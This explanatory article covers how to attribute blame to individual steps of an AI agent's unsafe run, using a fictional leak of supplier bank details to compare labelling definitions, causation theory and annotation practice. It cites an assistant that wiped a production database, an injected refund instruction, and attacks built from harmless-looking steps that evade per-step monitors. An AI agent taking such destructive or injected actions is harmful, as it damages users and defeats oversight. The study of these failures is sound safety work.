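# Assigning blame to individual steps in an AI agent's unsafe episode

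## What it means to blame a step in an agent's run

Step-level blame assignment is the task of finding, in the record of an AI agent's run that ended badly, the action or actions responsible. Researchers who debug agents call this failure attribution, and those who train agents study a closely related problem called credit assignment. The task exists because an agent acts many times, each action changes the situation for the next, and damage often shows up long after the choice that led to it.

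### Agents, steps and episodes

A large language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is such a model running in a loop, which *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes as repeated observation, reasoning, action and reflection. The action is usually a tool call, in which the model writes a request, such as to read a file or send an email, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as new text. That surrounding software is called the harness, and Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent" to mean the model and the harness together. Some tool calls only gather information, while others, which *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls consequential actions, change something outside the conversation.

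A step is one action by the agent together with the tool result it gets back. *ToolSafe* (2026), a paper on checking tool calls before they run, writes the action at step t as aₜ and the resulting observation as oₜ. The history before step t is the list of pairs (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁). A check on step t can use this history, the user's request and the proposed action aₜ, but not oₜ, because the action has not run yet.

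An episode, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full record of one run's instructions, actions, tool results and outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives episode lengths from 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

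An outcome judge also has to decide whether the episode ended well. The judge may be a program, a person or another language model, and it should check the state of the world rather than the agent's closing words. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by announcing a flight booking, where the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Outcome judges make mistakes too. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test scored the episode as a failure. Errors like this in the verdict on an episode carry over to the labels on its steps.

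### A leaked supplier report

This fictional episode uses round probabilities to keep the arithmetic easy. An employee asks an agent to send a supplier report to the company's auditor, J. Marsh.

| Step | What happens | Chance of a leak after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent lists a folder. | 0.2 |
| 2 | It looks up the contact and gets two people called J. Marsh, one of them outside the audit firm. | 0.2 |
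| 3 | It builds the attachment with suppliers' bank details in it. | 0.4 |
| 4 | It addresses the draft to the outsider without checking. | 1 |
| 5 | It sends the email. | 1 (the leak has happened) |
| 6 | It reports success. | 1 |

The harm is that an outsider now has the bank details. This happens only if the agent both includes the details in the report and picks the wrong address. The real auditor may see the details, and a report without them would do no damage if an outsider received it. When rerun from the start, the agent includes the details with probability 0.5 and, independently, picks the wrong address with probability 0.4. It always sends the report, so the chance of a leak is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Out of ten typical runs, two leak the details, three send them to the auditor, two send a harmless report to the wrong person, and three send a harmless report to the auditor.

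Step 3 is an enabling step, which is a step that is harmless alone but makes a later harm possible or more likely. It doubles the chance of a leak, from 0.2 to 0.4, but nothing has gone wrong yet when the agent takes it. Step 2 also fits this definition, though less clearly, since without the second J. Marsh there would have been no wrong address to pick. *AgentHazard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, uses cases with this pattern, each pairing a harmful objective with a sequence of operations that look legitimate one at a time. The attacks succeeded 73.63% of the time against the model Qwen3-Coder running in the Claude Code harness. Those sequences were designed to cause harm, whereas the supplier report leaks by accident, but in both cases a reviewer who inspects each step in isolation will approve the enabling step.

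### Why a verdict on the whole episode is not enough

An outcome judge that inspects outgoing mail would mark the supplier-report episode unsafe. A developer who has only that mark cannot tell whether to strip bank details from attachments, make the agent confirm ambiguous names, or require a human click before anything goes out. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out that an ordinary program throws an exception where it fails, while an agent can fail silently and carry on, so in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) established automated failure attribution as a research problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They observed that developers trace failures back by hand, and argued that finer-grained tests give developers more numbers without showing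 which component to repair.

The same gap appears in the numbers used for training. Reinforcement learning lets the agent attempt a task several times, scores each episode, and makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. A common scheme gives each episode i an advantage, Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n, which is its score minus the group's average, and applies that number to every step in the episode. Suppose the ten typical runs above score 1 without a leak and 0 with one. The average is 0.8, so every step in the two leaking runs receives −0.8, including the harmless folder listing. Every step in the other eight receives +0.2, even in the two runs where the agent wrote to the wrong J. Marsh without causing a leak.

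Averaged over all ten runs, the signal points in the right direction, with −0.3 for picking the wrong address, +0.2 for picking the right one, and 0 for listing the folder. But *InT* (2026), a work on training models to reason, warns that noise can overwhelm the signal over hundreds of steps. For agents, Zhang notes that dozens of correct actions get the same penalty as the one wrong tool call that preceded them at turn 3. When every attempt in a group ends the same way, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this happened in 59–64% of groups in preliminary training runs on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. All these observations come from agents and models failing at tasks, but the arithmetic would be the same for a safety score.

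Preventing harm also requires catching the unsafe step early. In July 2025 an AI coding assistant wiped a startup's production database during what should have been a routine migration. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) stress in *StepShield* that the assistant's actions looked benign until the damage was irreversible. They object that safety benchmarks give one verdict after the run ends, so a detector that raises the alarm at step 8, in time to help, scores the same as one that raises it at step 48.

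A monitor can also raise an alarm too soon. If it halted the supplier-report agent whenever bank details entered an attachment, it would stop five of the ten typical runs, including three in which the attachment was going to the right person. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with an authorised report that draws on personal data, where a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as the agent reads the data will block legitimate work.

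### Cause, rule-breaking and the last chance to stop

Blaming a step can mean saying that it caused the harm, that it broke a rule, or that somebody could still have stopped the harm at that point. People easily confuse these meanings because in simple accidents one action fits all three. In the supplier-report episode, no single step does.

A step caused the harm if a different action at that step would have prevented the harm or made it less likely. Steps 3 and 4 both qualify, since changing either one prevents the leak. Step 5 is harder to classify because the leak requires the email, but the agent always sends it, so the leak was already settled by then. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with an embedded instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, and then calls the refund tool. Shah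 argues that blaming the call mistakes the mechanical consequence of a decision for the decision itself. Shah also claims that this is the usual situation, but supports the claim with the example rather than a count of real episodes.

Even a question about what led to an action has to be specific. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) treats the auditor's question as part of the problem, since asking which policy governed an action can lead to a different earlier step than another question about the same action. For the leaked report, "where did this address come from?" leads to step 2, and "why were bank details in the file?" leads to step 3. These answers concern the visible record, not what went on inside the model.

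Whether a step breaks a rule depends on the action and the rule, whatever happens afterwards. In the two typical runs where the agent sends a harmless report to the wrong J. Marsh, it skips a required check but nobody is harmed. Lin and colleagues built a benchmark around such cases. Their agent may refund the correct charge, in the correct amount, without establishing that the charge was a duplicate, and a judge who sees only the end state would find nothing wrong. Conversely, step 3 contributed to the leak but may not have broken any rule. Which step broke a rule also depends on the rule's wording. The violation is at step 5 if the rule is that bank details may leave the company only for the audit firm, but at step 4 if the rule is that the agent must confirm an ambiguous recipient before addressing a message.

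The last chance to stop the leak was at step 5, where blocking the email would have kept the bank details inside the company. Blocking step 6 would have achieved nothing. Gu and colleagues call step 5 the last preventable step, and such a step need not contain a mistake. Intervening at other steps can also help. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy can rescue the run, and so can correcting the refund amount at step 40, but only the first repair fixes the original error.

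Finding a mistake and preventing its effects may be separate skills, at least for some models. Canale and Soulis tested four models in both roles on the same 62 runs from a simulated retailer's back office, all of them honest task failures. In one role, the model was given the complete run and the fact that it had failed, and could replace one action. In the other, it was given the run step by step, without the outcome, and could replace one irreversible action before it took effect. The score was the rise in the agent's success rate compared with letting the agent repeat its original action. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45.2 percentage points in hindsight and 30.6 points live. The other three models showed no significant gap between the roles.

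Part of the difficulty is that a live supervisor trying to stop the harm has only part of the record, while an investigator looking for a cause can wait for all of it. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits by the record available to the auditor: the agent's configuration before a run, a growing portion of the record during it, and the whole record afterwards.

### Where step labels come from

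There are five main ways to produce a label:

- People can read the record and mark the step at fault, or several steps, as in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).
- A language model can do the reading instead, which Zhang and colleagues tried on failures that human experts had already labelled.
- A researcher can rerun the episode from an earlier step, as Shah does, and count how often the bad outcome returns.
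- A researcher can measure how much each part of the history raised the model's probability of taking the harmful action, the approach of *The Why Behind the Action* (2026).
- A developer can train a process reward model, a second model that scores each step rather than only the final outcome.

Much of the evidence about how well these methods work comes from research on task failures. Zhao and colleagues list eight earlier benchmarks for diagnosing finished runs. One of them, R-Judge, covers safety risks, but Felicia and colleagues say it gives only a single verdict per run. Most of the others collect runs in which agents failed at their assigned work. The dataset of Zhang and colleagues, for example, holds 184 labelled runs in which agents failed to answer a question correctly. Results on wrong answers may not carry over to harms, because an agent can do what its user asked and cause damage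 along the way. If the agent had emailed its report to both people called J. Marsh, the auditor would have received it and the run would have passed a check on task success, but the bank details would still have leaked.

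## Choosing which step the label should name

A careful labeller could name step 2, 3, 4 or 5 of the supplier-report episode, depending on the instructions. Some existing definitions pick out a mistake, others pick out a dangerous action or a chance to intervene, and some record several steps.

### The decisive error and the first unsafe step

Zhang and colleagues label the earliest decisive error, a definition they wrote for agents that answer questions wrongly. Let Z(τ) be 1 if episode τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a step t at which the agent made a mistake, put a correct action in its place, keep the earlier steps, and adjust the later ones to fit. Call the new episode τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if the correction turns failure into success:

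Δₜ(τ) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0; otherwise Δₜ(τ) = 0.

If several mistakes are decisive, the label names the earliest, t* = min {t : Δₜ(τ) = 1}. Because the episodes involve several agents taking turns, the full label gives both the agent and the step. The same formula works for safety if Z(τ) = 1 means that harm occurred.

In the supplier-report episode, listing the folder and looking up the contact were not mistakes. Step 3 is harder to judge because the auditor was allowed to see the bank details but may not have needed them. If the report should have left them out, step 3 was a mistake, and it is the decisive error because correcting it would have prevented the leak. If the auditor did need them, step 3 was correct and the decisive error is step 4.

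Zhang and colleagues adjust later steps "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that repairs every later mistake as well. Suppose the agent had opened the wrong folder at step 1, noticed, and gone back. If a labeller corrects that slip and makes everything after it correct too, the leak disappears, and a harmless slip counts as the decisive error. Under a stricter reading, the labeller corrects only one step and then lets the agent carry on as it usually would. Correcting the wrong folder then leaves the chance of a leak at 0.2, while correcting step 3 or step 4 brings it to zero. The stricter reading is more useful, though applying it properly requires rerunning the agent.

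The annotators followed a looser guideline than the formula. They were to choose the agent directly responsible, with "some subjectivity" allowed, and to prefer the one with the most serious mistake if several had erred. They then chose one of that agent's steps. The most serious mistake may not be the earliest decisive one. Suppose one agent puts unneeded bank details in a report and a second agent addresses the report to a stranger. The formula selects the first agent's step, but many annotators would call the second agent's mistake more serious.

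A first unsafe step is the earliest action that breaks the safety rule or causes the hazard, whether or not an earlier mistake led to it. Felicia and colleagues call it the divergence point, the first step at which the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. They identify it by the smallest action that amounts to the violation. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a first hazard step as the earliest one where carrying out the proposed action would lead directly to a concrete hazard. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder, and later creates a public link to it. Each operation looks routine, but the link exposes the file.

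If the company allows bank details to go only to the audit firm, then under both definitions the label for the supplier report should name step 5, because a draft addressed to an outsider exposes nothing until the agent sends it.

Researchers who agree on this label can still disagree about alarms that come before it. Felicia and colleagues give an early alarm no credit because they regard it as a false alarm on innocent work. Lin, Yu and colleagues count it as a success. Their guardrail intervened before the first hazard step in 96.3% of the unsafe runs in SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs in which risk builds up gradually, and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe runs. The two groups would therefore score an alarm at step 3 of the supplier report differently.

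The data partly explains this. Felicia and colleagues had language models write runs that turn rogue at a chosen step, and checked that the earlier steps contained no detectable violation, so a monitor has little basis for raising an alarm before that step. In a real episode, an earlier enabling step may give good grounds for an alarm.

For training, Lin, Yu and colleagues also give partial labels to the steps leading up to the hazard. If the first hazard is at step tₕ, an earlier step t within a fixed window receives exp(−(tₕ − t − 1)/ρ), where ρ sets how fast the label fades with distance. With ρ = 2 and a window long enough to cover the whole supplier-report episode, steps 1 to 5 would receive about 0.22, 0.37, 0.61, 1 and 1. Step 1, the folder listing, gets 0.22 although it did not change the chance of a leak, and step 3 gets more than step 2 only because it came later. These labels may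 be good training targets for an early-warning system, but they measure how close a step is to the harm rather than how much it contributed.

### Labels that cover several steps

Gu and colleagues mark three points in every unsafe run. The signal, s, is the first step at which the risk is visible. The boundary, b, is the step whose execution violates the policy, and h is the last preventable step. These satisfy s ≤ b ≤ h, and a monitor can justifiably intervene at any step from s to h.

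For the supplier report, s = 2, because the lookup returns two people called J. Marsh. Both b and h are 5, because sending the email at step 5 breaks the rule and does the damage. If the rule required confirming an ambiguous recipient first, b would be 4 and h would still be 5.

Gu and colleagues had a language model place the landmarks, and instructed it that the signal must be something the agent does and that risky input from outside is not enough. The second J. Marsh appears in a tool result, so a labeller who followed the instructions strictly would place the signal at step 3 or 4. A live monitor would also have to wait until step 3, because it judges each action before it runs and would first see the lookup's result when the agent proposed that step.

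The instructions for the boundary are broader than the formal definition. They include an action that "materially enables" the harm, but exclude harmless information gathering. This exclusion rules out steps 1 and 2 but not step 3, where the agent builds something the leak requires. A labeller following the instructions could therefore defend step 3 or 4 as the boundary, while the formal definition puts it at step 5.

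A different format includes the enabling steps in the label without calling any of them the boundary. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels the action being explained with a pair, A = (P, H). P is exactly one primary cause, which can be any earlier part of the record, including a user's instruction, a tool result or a stored memory. H is a chain, possibly empty, of other contributing parts of the record in the order they occurred. Neither P nor H may include the action itself.

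For the supplier report, the action to explain is step 5. A natural label has step 4 as the primary cause and steps 2 and 3 as the chain. Another labeller could choose the employee's request as the primary cause, because the name in it matched two people. That choice would not be possible if labels were restricted to the agent's steps.

Chen and colleagues considered listing all the causes without ordering them or naming a primary one. They rejected this because such a list would not separate the part that most directly determined the action from parts that passed on information or provided context. They also expected annotators to agree less. Of their 1,351 labelled runs, 532 end in an unsafe action. They marked an attack chain, which traces how an attacker's influence spread, in 127 of these, and an execution chain, which traces how the agent carried out the harm, in 215. In one run, a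 user spends several turns building a pretext before giving the instruction that becomes the primary cause, and the agent's tool calls then lead to stored credentials. A label naming only the instruction would omit the pretext.

| Label | Step in the supplier report |
|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | 3 if including bank details was a mistake, otherwise 4 |
| First unsafe step | 5 |
| First visible sign | 2 |
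| Boundary | 5 |
| Last preventable step | 5 |
| Primary cause and chain | 4, with 2 and 3 in the chain |

Two competent labellers can disagree even when they use the same row of this table. Suppose both are looking for the earliest decisive error. One believes that a supplier report should contain only payment totals, and names step 3. The other believes that auditors need account numbers to match payments, and names step 4. Both have read the record correctly, and only someone who knows what the report was supposed to contain can settle their disagreement. A third labeller looking for the first unsafe step would name step 5, which would not contradict either answer.

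A dataset should store each label with the definition used to choose the step and the rule or task requirement that the labeller applied. Without them, a later user cannot tell whether the labeller made a mistake or correctly answered a different question.

### What makes a step a cause

The decisive-error definition is a version of the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. Zhang and colleagues apply the test only to mistakes.

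Without that restriction, every step that the harm needed passes the test, however innocent it was. Steps 3 and 4 pass, but so do the lookup that supplied the wrong address and the employee's request. The result also depends on what would have happened instead. Listing the folder passes if the agent had no other way to find the supplier data, because there would then have been no report to leak, but it fails if the agent would have found the same files with a search.

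The test can also miss harmful steps. Suppose the agent had emailed the report to the outsider and also shared a copy with the same person through an online folder. The details would still have leaked if the agent had skipped either action, so neither passes the test, although together they released the data.

In a more awkward example from Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Yet nearly everyone would say that she broke the bottle and Billy did not.

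Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of actual causation, meaning the causation of one particular event by another, that handles these cases. It starts from a model, which consists of variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. For the original supplier report, one equation is enough: leak = min(D, W). D is 1 if the report contains bank details, W is 1 if the address is wrong, and the leak happens only if both are 1. In such a model, an event A is an actual cause of a harm B if it meets these conditions:

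- A and B both happened.
- The investigator can find a setting of other variables under which changing A would prevent B. With A unchanged, B must still happen under that setting, even if the investigator restores events on the path from A to B to their real values.
- A includes nothing superfluous. If dropping a match caused a fire, "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause.

The second condition distinguishes the email in the two-route leak from Billy's throw. To test the email, the investigator supposes that the agent never shared the folder. The leak then depends on the email, so the email is a cause. The same reasoning makes the shared folder a cause. To test Billy's throw, the investigator supposes that Suzy did not throw, and the bottle's breaking then seems to depend on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Once the investigator restores that fact, the bottle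 stays whole even though Billy throws, so his throw fails the condition.

Philosophers and computer scientists still dispute how to define actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential accounts of causation, but reports severe criticism, dozens of attempted improvements and several revisions. Halpern and Pearl grant that it is hard to argue that any definition is the right one.

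A more practical concern for someone labelling agent episodes is that the answer depends on the causal model. An investigator who treats the company's contact list as fixed background cannot name the second J. Marsh as a cause, but one who includes the list as a variable can. Halpern relates this to the legal distinction between causes and conditions, such as the oxygen in a forest fire. Halpern and Pearl consider the dependence an advantage because it turns an argument about causes into an argument about which model better describes the situation. It also gives two labellers another way to disagree without either making an error.

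Actual causation is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters must switch sides before the outcome depends on any one of the remaining votes, so each winning voter has responsibility 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. In a 6–5 win, the outcome already depends on each winning vote, so k = 0 and each of those voters has responsibility 1.

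In the original supplier report, steps 3 and 4 both have responsibility 1, because changing either would have prevented the leak. In the two-route version, the email and the shared folder have responsibility 1/2 each, because one route has to be closed before the other becomes critical. Building the attachment still has responsibility 1, because both routes needed it, so this enabling step scores twice as high as either action that released the data.

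This result makes sense because the measure counts how many backup causes the harm had. It does not measure fault, and its values are not shares of a total, unlike Shapley values, which split an effect among its causes.

### When an enabling step deserves blame

Steps 3 and 4 both caused the leak, so causation alone cannot show whether the agent was wrong to include the bank details. Possible criteria are what the agent could know at the time, whether it broke a rule, how much the step raised the chance of harm, and whether a safer option was available. Each works poorly when used alone.

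**What the agent could know.** Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose drug kills a patient through a side effect. The doctor may have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, but perhaps deserves no blame if nobody could have expected the side effect. They define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person knew or, for some purposes, should have known.

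In the supplier report example, when the agent builds the attachment, there is a 0.4 chance that it will later pick the wrong address. If it does, step 3 has responsibility 1, and otherwise there is no leak to be responsible for. The degree of blame for step 3 is therefore 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. At step 4, the bank details are already in the attachment, and the lookup has shown that one J. Marsh works outside the audit firm. An agent that had read the result properly would have known that sending the report to that person's address would leak the details, so the degree of blame for step 4 is 1.

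The ranking is sensible, but the figure for step 3 is based on the assumption that the agent should know how often it picks wrong addresses. A developer with records of earlier runs might know that, while the agent might not. But if the labeller judges the agent only by what it knew, the agent could escape blame by never reading the lookup result. A "should have known" standard avoids this, but the labeller then has to decide which checks the agent should have made.

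The label could name the step that broke a written rule. Such a rule can settle which checks were required, and it makes labels easier to defend. Labellers may still invent rules after seeing the harm. Gu and colleagues have a second model check the proposed labels for consent requirements that the policy never stated and for harms that are only hypothetical. Either error would make an enabling step seem at fault when it wasn't.

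But rules have gaps. If the auditor had asked only for totals and no rule covered attachments, a labeller relying on rules could not criticise step 3. Ordinary practice can fill some of these gaps. For example, the labeller could ask whether supplier reports at this company normally contain bank details. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) similarly adds assumptions about what is normal to the Halpern–Pearl definition, to handle cases where the definition clashed with intuition.

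One criterion is how much a step raised the chance of harm. Step 3, in which the agent included the details, raised the chance of a leak from 0.2 to 0.4. The 0.2 is an average over runs in which the agent includes the details and runs in which it leaves them out. If the baseline is only the runs that leave them out, where a leak is impossible, the increase is from 0 to 0.4. A labeller has to choose one of these baselines before using the number.

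The increase also depends on how careless the agent is later. Suppose the agent picked the wrong address in only 1% of runs. Step 3 would then raise the chance of a leak from 0.005 to 0.01. The agent would have built the same attachment for the same reasons, but the increase would be 40 times smaller. A measure that depends this much on the agent's later behavior is a poor basis for judging whether step 3 itself was wrong.

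**Whether a safer route was open.** Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, though they accept that moral judgement seems to need both. In their example, Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging his decision morally would also require considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

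For an agent, the safer alternative must also complete the task. Doing nothing would always have prevented the leak, so if inaction counted, every enabling step would be blameworthy. The agent could have done the same job more safely by leaving out the account numbers if the auditor needed only totals. If the auditor needed the numbers, the agent had to include them, and it could still confirm the recipient afterwards.

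Comparing an unsafe run with a harmless twin can help check all these judgements. Gu and colleagues pair the unsafe runs they generate with harmless runs that have the same goal and opening but differ in one respect, such as a permission or a recipient. In a harmless twin of the supplier report, the agent would include the same attachment but send it to the real auditor. If step 3 is acceptable in the twin, the labeller should not condemn it in the original merely because a leak followed. Any reason for blaming it, such as the auditor having asked only for totals, has to apply to both runs.

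These considerations support blaming an enabling step if it broke a rule that applied at the time, or if the agent had both enough information to see the danger and a safer way to do the same job. Steps that meet this standard can then be ranked partly by how much they raised the chance of harm.

By this rule, step 3 was at fault if the auditor needed only totals, because the agent had already seen that the recipient was ambiguous and could have left out the bank details. If the auditor needed those details, step 3 was not at fault. Step 2 was not at fault in either case, because looking up the contact was how the agent could discover the ambiguity. Step 4 was at fault in both cases, because the agent could have asked the employee which J. Marsh to write to.

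The rule requires no claim about what the agent intended. A footnote in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) cites work by Weiner in which blame roughly means blameworthiness plus intention. In those terms, a step label records only blameworthiness.

### Which definition suits which purpose

Someone repairing an agent should look for decisive errors, because correcting one would have changed the outcome. But the earliest-step rule can leave a second fault unrecorded. If the label names step 3 and the developer removes bank details from the report, this leak will not recur. The agent will still write to the wrong J. Marsh in 40% of runs, though, and the next document it sends might be just as sensitive. For repair, it is better to record every decisive error and name only the earliest when a benchmark requires a single answer.

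Someone designing or testing a live monitor needs the landmarks. In the supplier report, they show that the monitor could reasonably ask a question once the ambiguous name appeared, and had to block the email at step 5. A single label on step 5 would be enough to test a filter on outgoing mail, but with only that label, a helpful question at step 4 would count as premature.

The first unsafe step is the best choice for checking compliance, provided the label also identifies the rule it broke. It gives the auditor a specific action to compare with a specific requirement, and it works even when nobody was harmed. It is less useful for explaining an accident, because it leaves out how the agent came to take that action.

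For an incident investigation, it is better to name a primary cause and the chain of contributing steps, so that the ambiguous contact and the bank details stay in the record. The investigator should separately mark which of those steps were blameworthy, because a step can contribute without being at fault.

Training an agent to cause less harm calls for labels on the choices that changed the chance of harm. In the supplier report, these are steps 3 and 4. Step 4 is also the point of commitment, the latest step at which letting the agent choose again would still measurably change that chance. Penalising only step 5 could teach the agent to stop sending reports, even to the right person.

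## Having people label the steps

Once a team has chosen a definition, it can ask people to apply it to the records. The team writes a guideline, picks annotators, and decides how much of each record they may see. The annotators then label the runs, ideally without consulting each other, and note their reasons and any doubts. The team either settles any disagreements or keeps them in the data.

### The guideline and the annotators

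A guideline has to cover awkward cases, such as when a tool returns misleading information. Under the rule in *SearchAuditor* (2026), which covers failures by search agents, annotators label the step that made the tool call if the call itself was a mistake. Otherwise, they label the first step where the agent misread or misused the result. In the supplier report, looking up the contact in step 2 was reasonable, so annotators following this rule would label step 4, where the agent used the wrong address.

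The guideline for Who&When, the dataset of Zhang and colleagues, required annotators to choose one agent even when no step contained an obvious mistake. This gives every run a label, but later users cannot tell the forced choices from the clear ones. A safety guideline should let annotators answer "none of the agent's steps", because the harm may have come from a broken tool or a dangerous instruction.

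Annotators also need to know the work they are judging. Three specialists hired through the freelancing site Upwork labeled MP-Bench, the dataset in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They had between five and more than ten years' experience in AI. Candidates had to explain the task in an interview and then label several trial runs, which the researchers checked. For *OS-Sentinel*, a study of agents that operate phones, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) used college students with at least a year's experience of Android as annotators.

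Felicia and colleagues labelled their own data, using four authors who had worked in security engineering. They acknowledge this limitation but argue that crowdworkers lack the necessary expertise. Authors may share assumptions that are missing from the guideline, so their agreement could overstate how well outsiders would apply it. For the supplier report, the most useful annotator might be someone in finance who knows what auditors normally receive.

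### Whether annotators should know how the run ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. An annotator who has read about the leak may find it reckless to put bank details in the attachment, but might approve the same step in a run where the report reached the real auditor.

Annotators often know the outcome of the run they are labeling. Who&When contains only failed runs, and the MP-Bench annotators could see whether the run had reached the correct answer, and often the answer itself. Some labels require this knowledge, since an annotator can't identify a decisive error without knowing that the run failed. But an annotator judging whether the agent was at fault should use only what the agent could have known at the time.

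Annotators who label a run while it is happening cannot be influenced by its outcome. In *ToolComp* (2025), annotators rated each step of a tool-using model as correct or incorrect before the model continued. They rewrote every incorrect step, and the model carried on from the corrected version. However, this method cannot be used on an accident that has already happened, and because each mistake is corrected, the record does not show what it would have caused.

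Annotators can read a shortened version of an existing record. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026), a paper on driving data, proposes an audit in which annotators watch a video that stops when the original instruction was given, then decide whether a label could have been justified without seeing the future. In the supplier report, the record would end at step 3, and annotators would judge whether including the bank details was a mistake. If they object only after seeing the email go out, hindsight probably influenced their objection.

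The cause of a failure can be hard to find even when the annotator doesn't know the outcome. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a person with a software-engineering background read 40 coding-agent runs without knowing that 30 had failed and 10 had succeeded. The annotator reported a mistake in only one of the successful runs, but found none in seven of the failed ones.

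The researchers also restarted the agent many times from points within each failed run to estimate how its chance of success changed. Only two of the annotator's 23 labels on failed runs fell where that chance dropped most. For ten of the labels, the researchers had estimates from just before and just after the step, and in five of those the chance had not fallen. The experiment covered one annotator and one kind of task. It also cannot show how much hiding the outcomes reduced hindsight bias, because nobody labelled the same runs with the outcomes visible.

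Felicia and colleagues got better results with staged safety violations. Three security engineers read 100 runs step by step and flagged the first step that looked suspicious. For the three engineers, 89%, 93% and 94% of flags fell on the labelled violation or within the next three steps. But every run contained a violation, so the exercise could not show how often the engineers would have flagged a run without one.

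A team that wants to label both fault and cause can have annotators read each record twice. On the first reading, they see one step at a time and mark anything they would have objected to. On the second, they see the whole record and mark what led to the harm. A step they mark only on the second reading may well be a cause, but the label is weak evidence that the agent should have known better.

### Reaching a consensus in Who&When

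Zhang and colleagues divided their 184 failed runs equally among three experts in AI agents, who labelled them in three rounds:

1. Each expert labelled a share of the runs, naming the agent and step at fault and giving a reason. They separated the labels they were sure of from those they doubted.
2. The group discussed the doubtful labels. A majority was not enough, and they continued until everyone was persuaded.
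3. Each expert checked another's labels. The group discussed any problems and relabelled runs where necessary.

The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labeling, or about 27 minutes of work per run. If an agent had failed to find a fact online, the expert had to read the log and also visit the websites to see whether the fact was there. Even so, the experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain.

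Recording doubt let the group concentrate on the hardest cases. Confident labels were checked only by a colleague who could already see them, so mistakes among them got less scrutiny. A colleague who sees a plausible label may accept it even if they would not have chosen it themselves. Having a second expert label at least a sample of the confident cases from scratch would have been more expensive but more informative, and it would also have shown how often two experts agree when neither has seen the other's answer.

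The same problem arises when annotators start from a language model's draft. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, and two people then independently reviewed and finalised each one. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. But some of that agreement may have come from starting with the same draft. Having them label some runs without a draft would show how much.

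### Keeping the disagreement in MP-Bench

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* instead preserves each annotator's view. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs in which groups of agents worked on general research and web tasks. A hand-built system produced 169 of the runs, averaging 33 steps, and automatically assembled systems produced the other 120, averaging 8. Three annotators independently reviewed every run and marked each step as a mistake or not. For each mistake, they recorded the reason and what the agent should have done instead. A long run took each annotator about 31 minutes and a short one about 14, for a total of roughly 346 hours across all three.

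The three annotators often blamed different steps. Of the steps that at least one of them blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, exactly two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%. So when one annotator blamed a step, each of the other two also blamed it a little less than half the time, on average.

The paper argues that a failed run often has no single correct label, because judging a step depends on how the analyst thinks the work should have gone. Suppose a group of agents begins a research question by writing code. An analyst who would have searched the web first may blame that decision, while another who considers the code a reasonable start will blame a later step. Both answers are defensible, but a benchmark that accepts only one will mark the other wrong.

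The argument is plausible, but the percentages do not establish how often this happens. The annotators were looking for every mistake rather than the one that decided the outcome, so they could disagree about minor slips while agreeing about what ruined the run. Under the guideline, they also had to mark every occurrence of a repeated mistake. If an agent did something questionable five times and only one annotator objected, that one disagreement would add five steps to the 56.1%. Some of the disagreement may also come from annotators missing mistakes, especially in the longer runs. Sorting a sample of the annotators' written reasons could help separate these possibilities, and would test the argument better than the percentages can.

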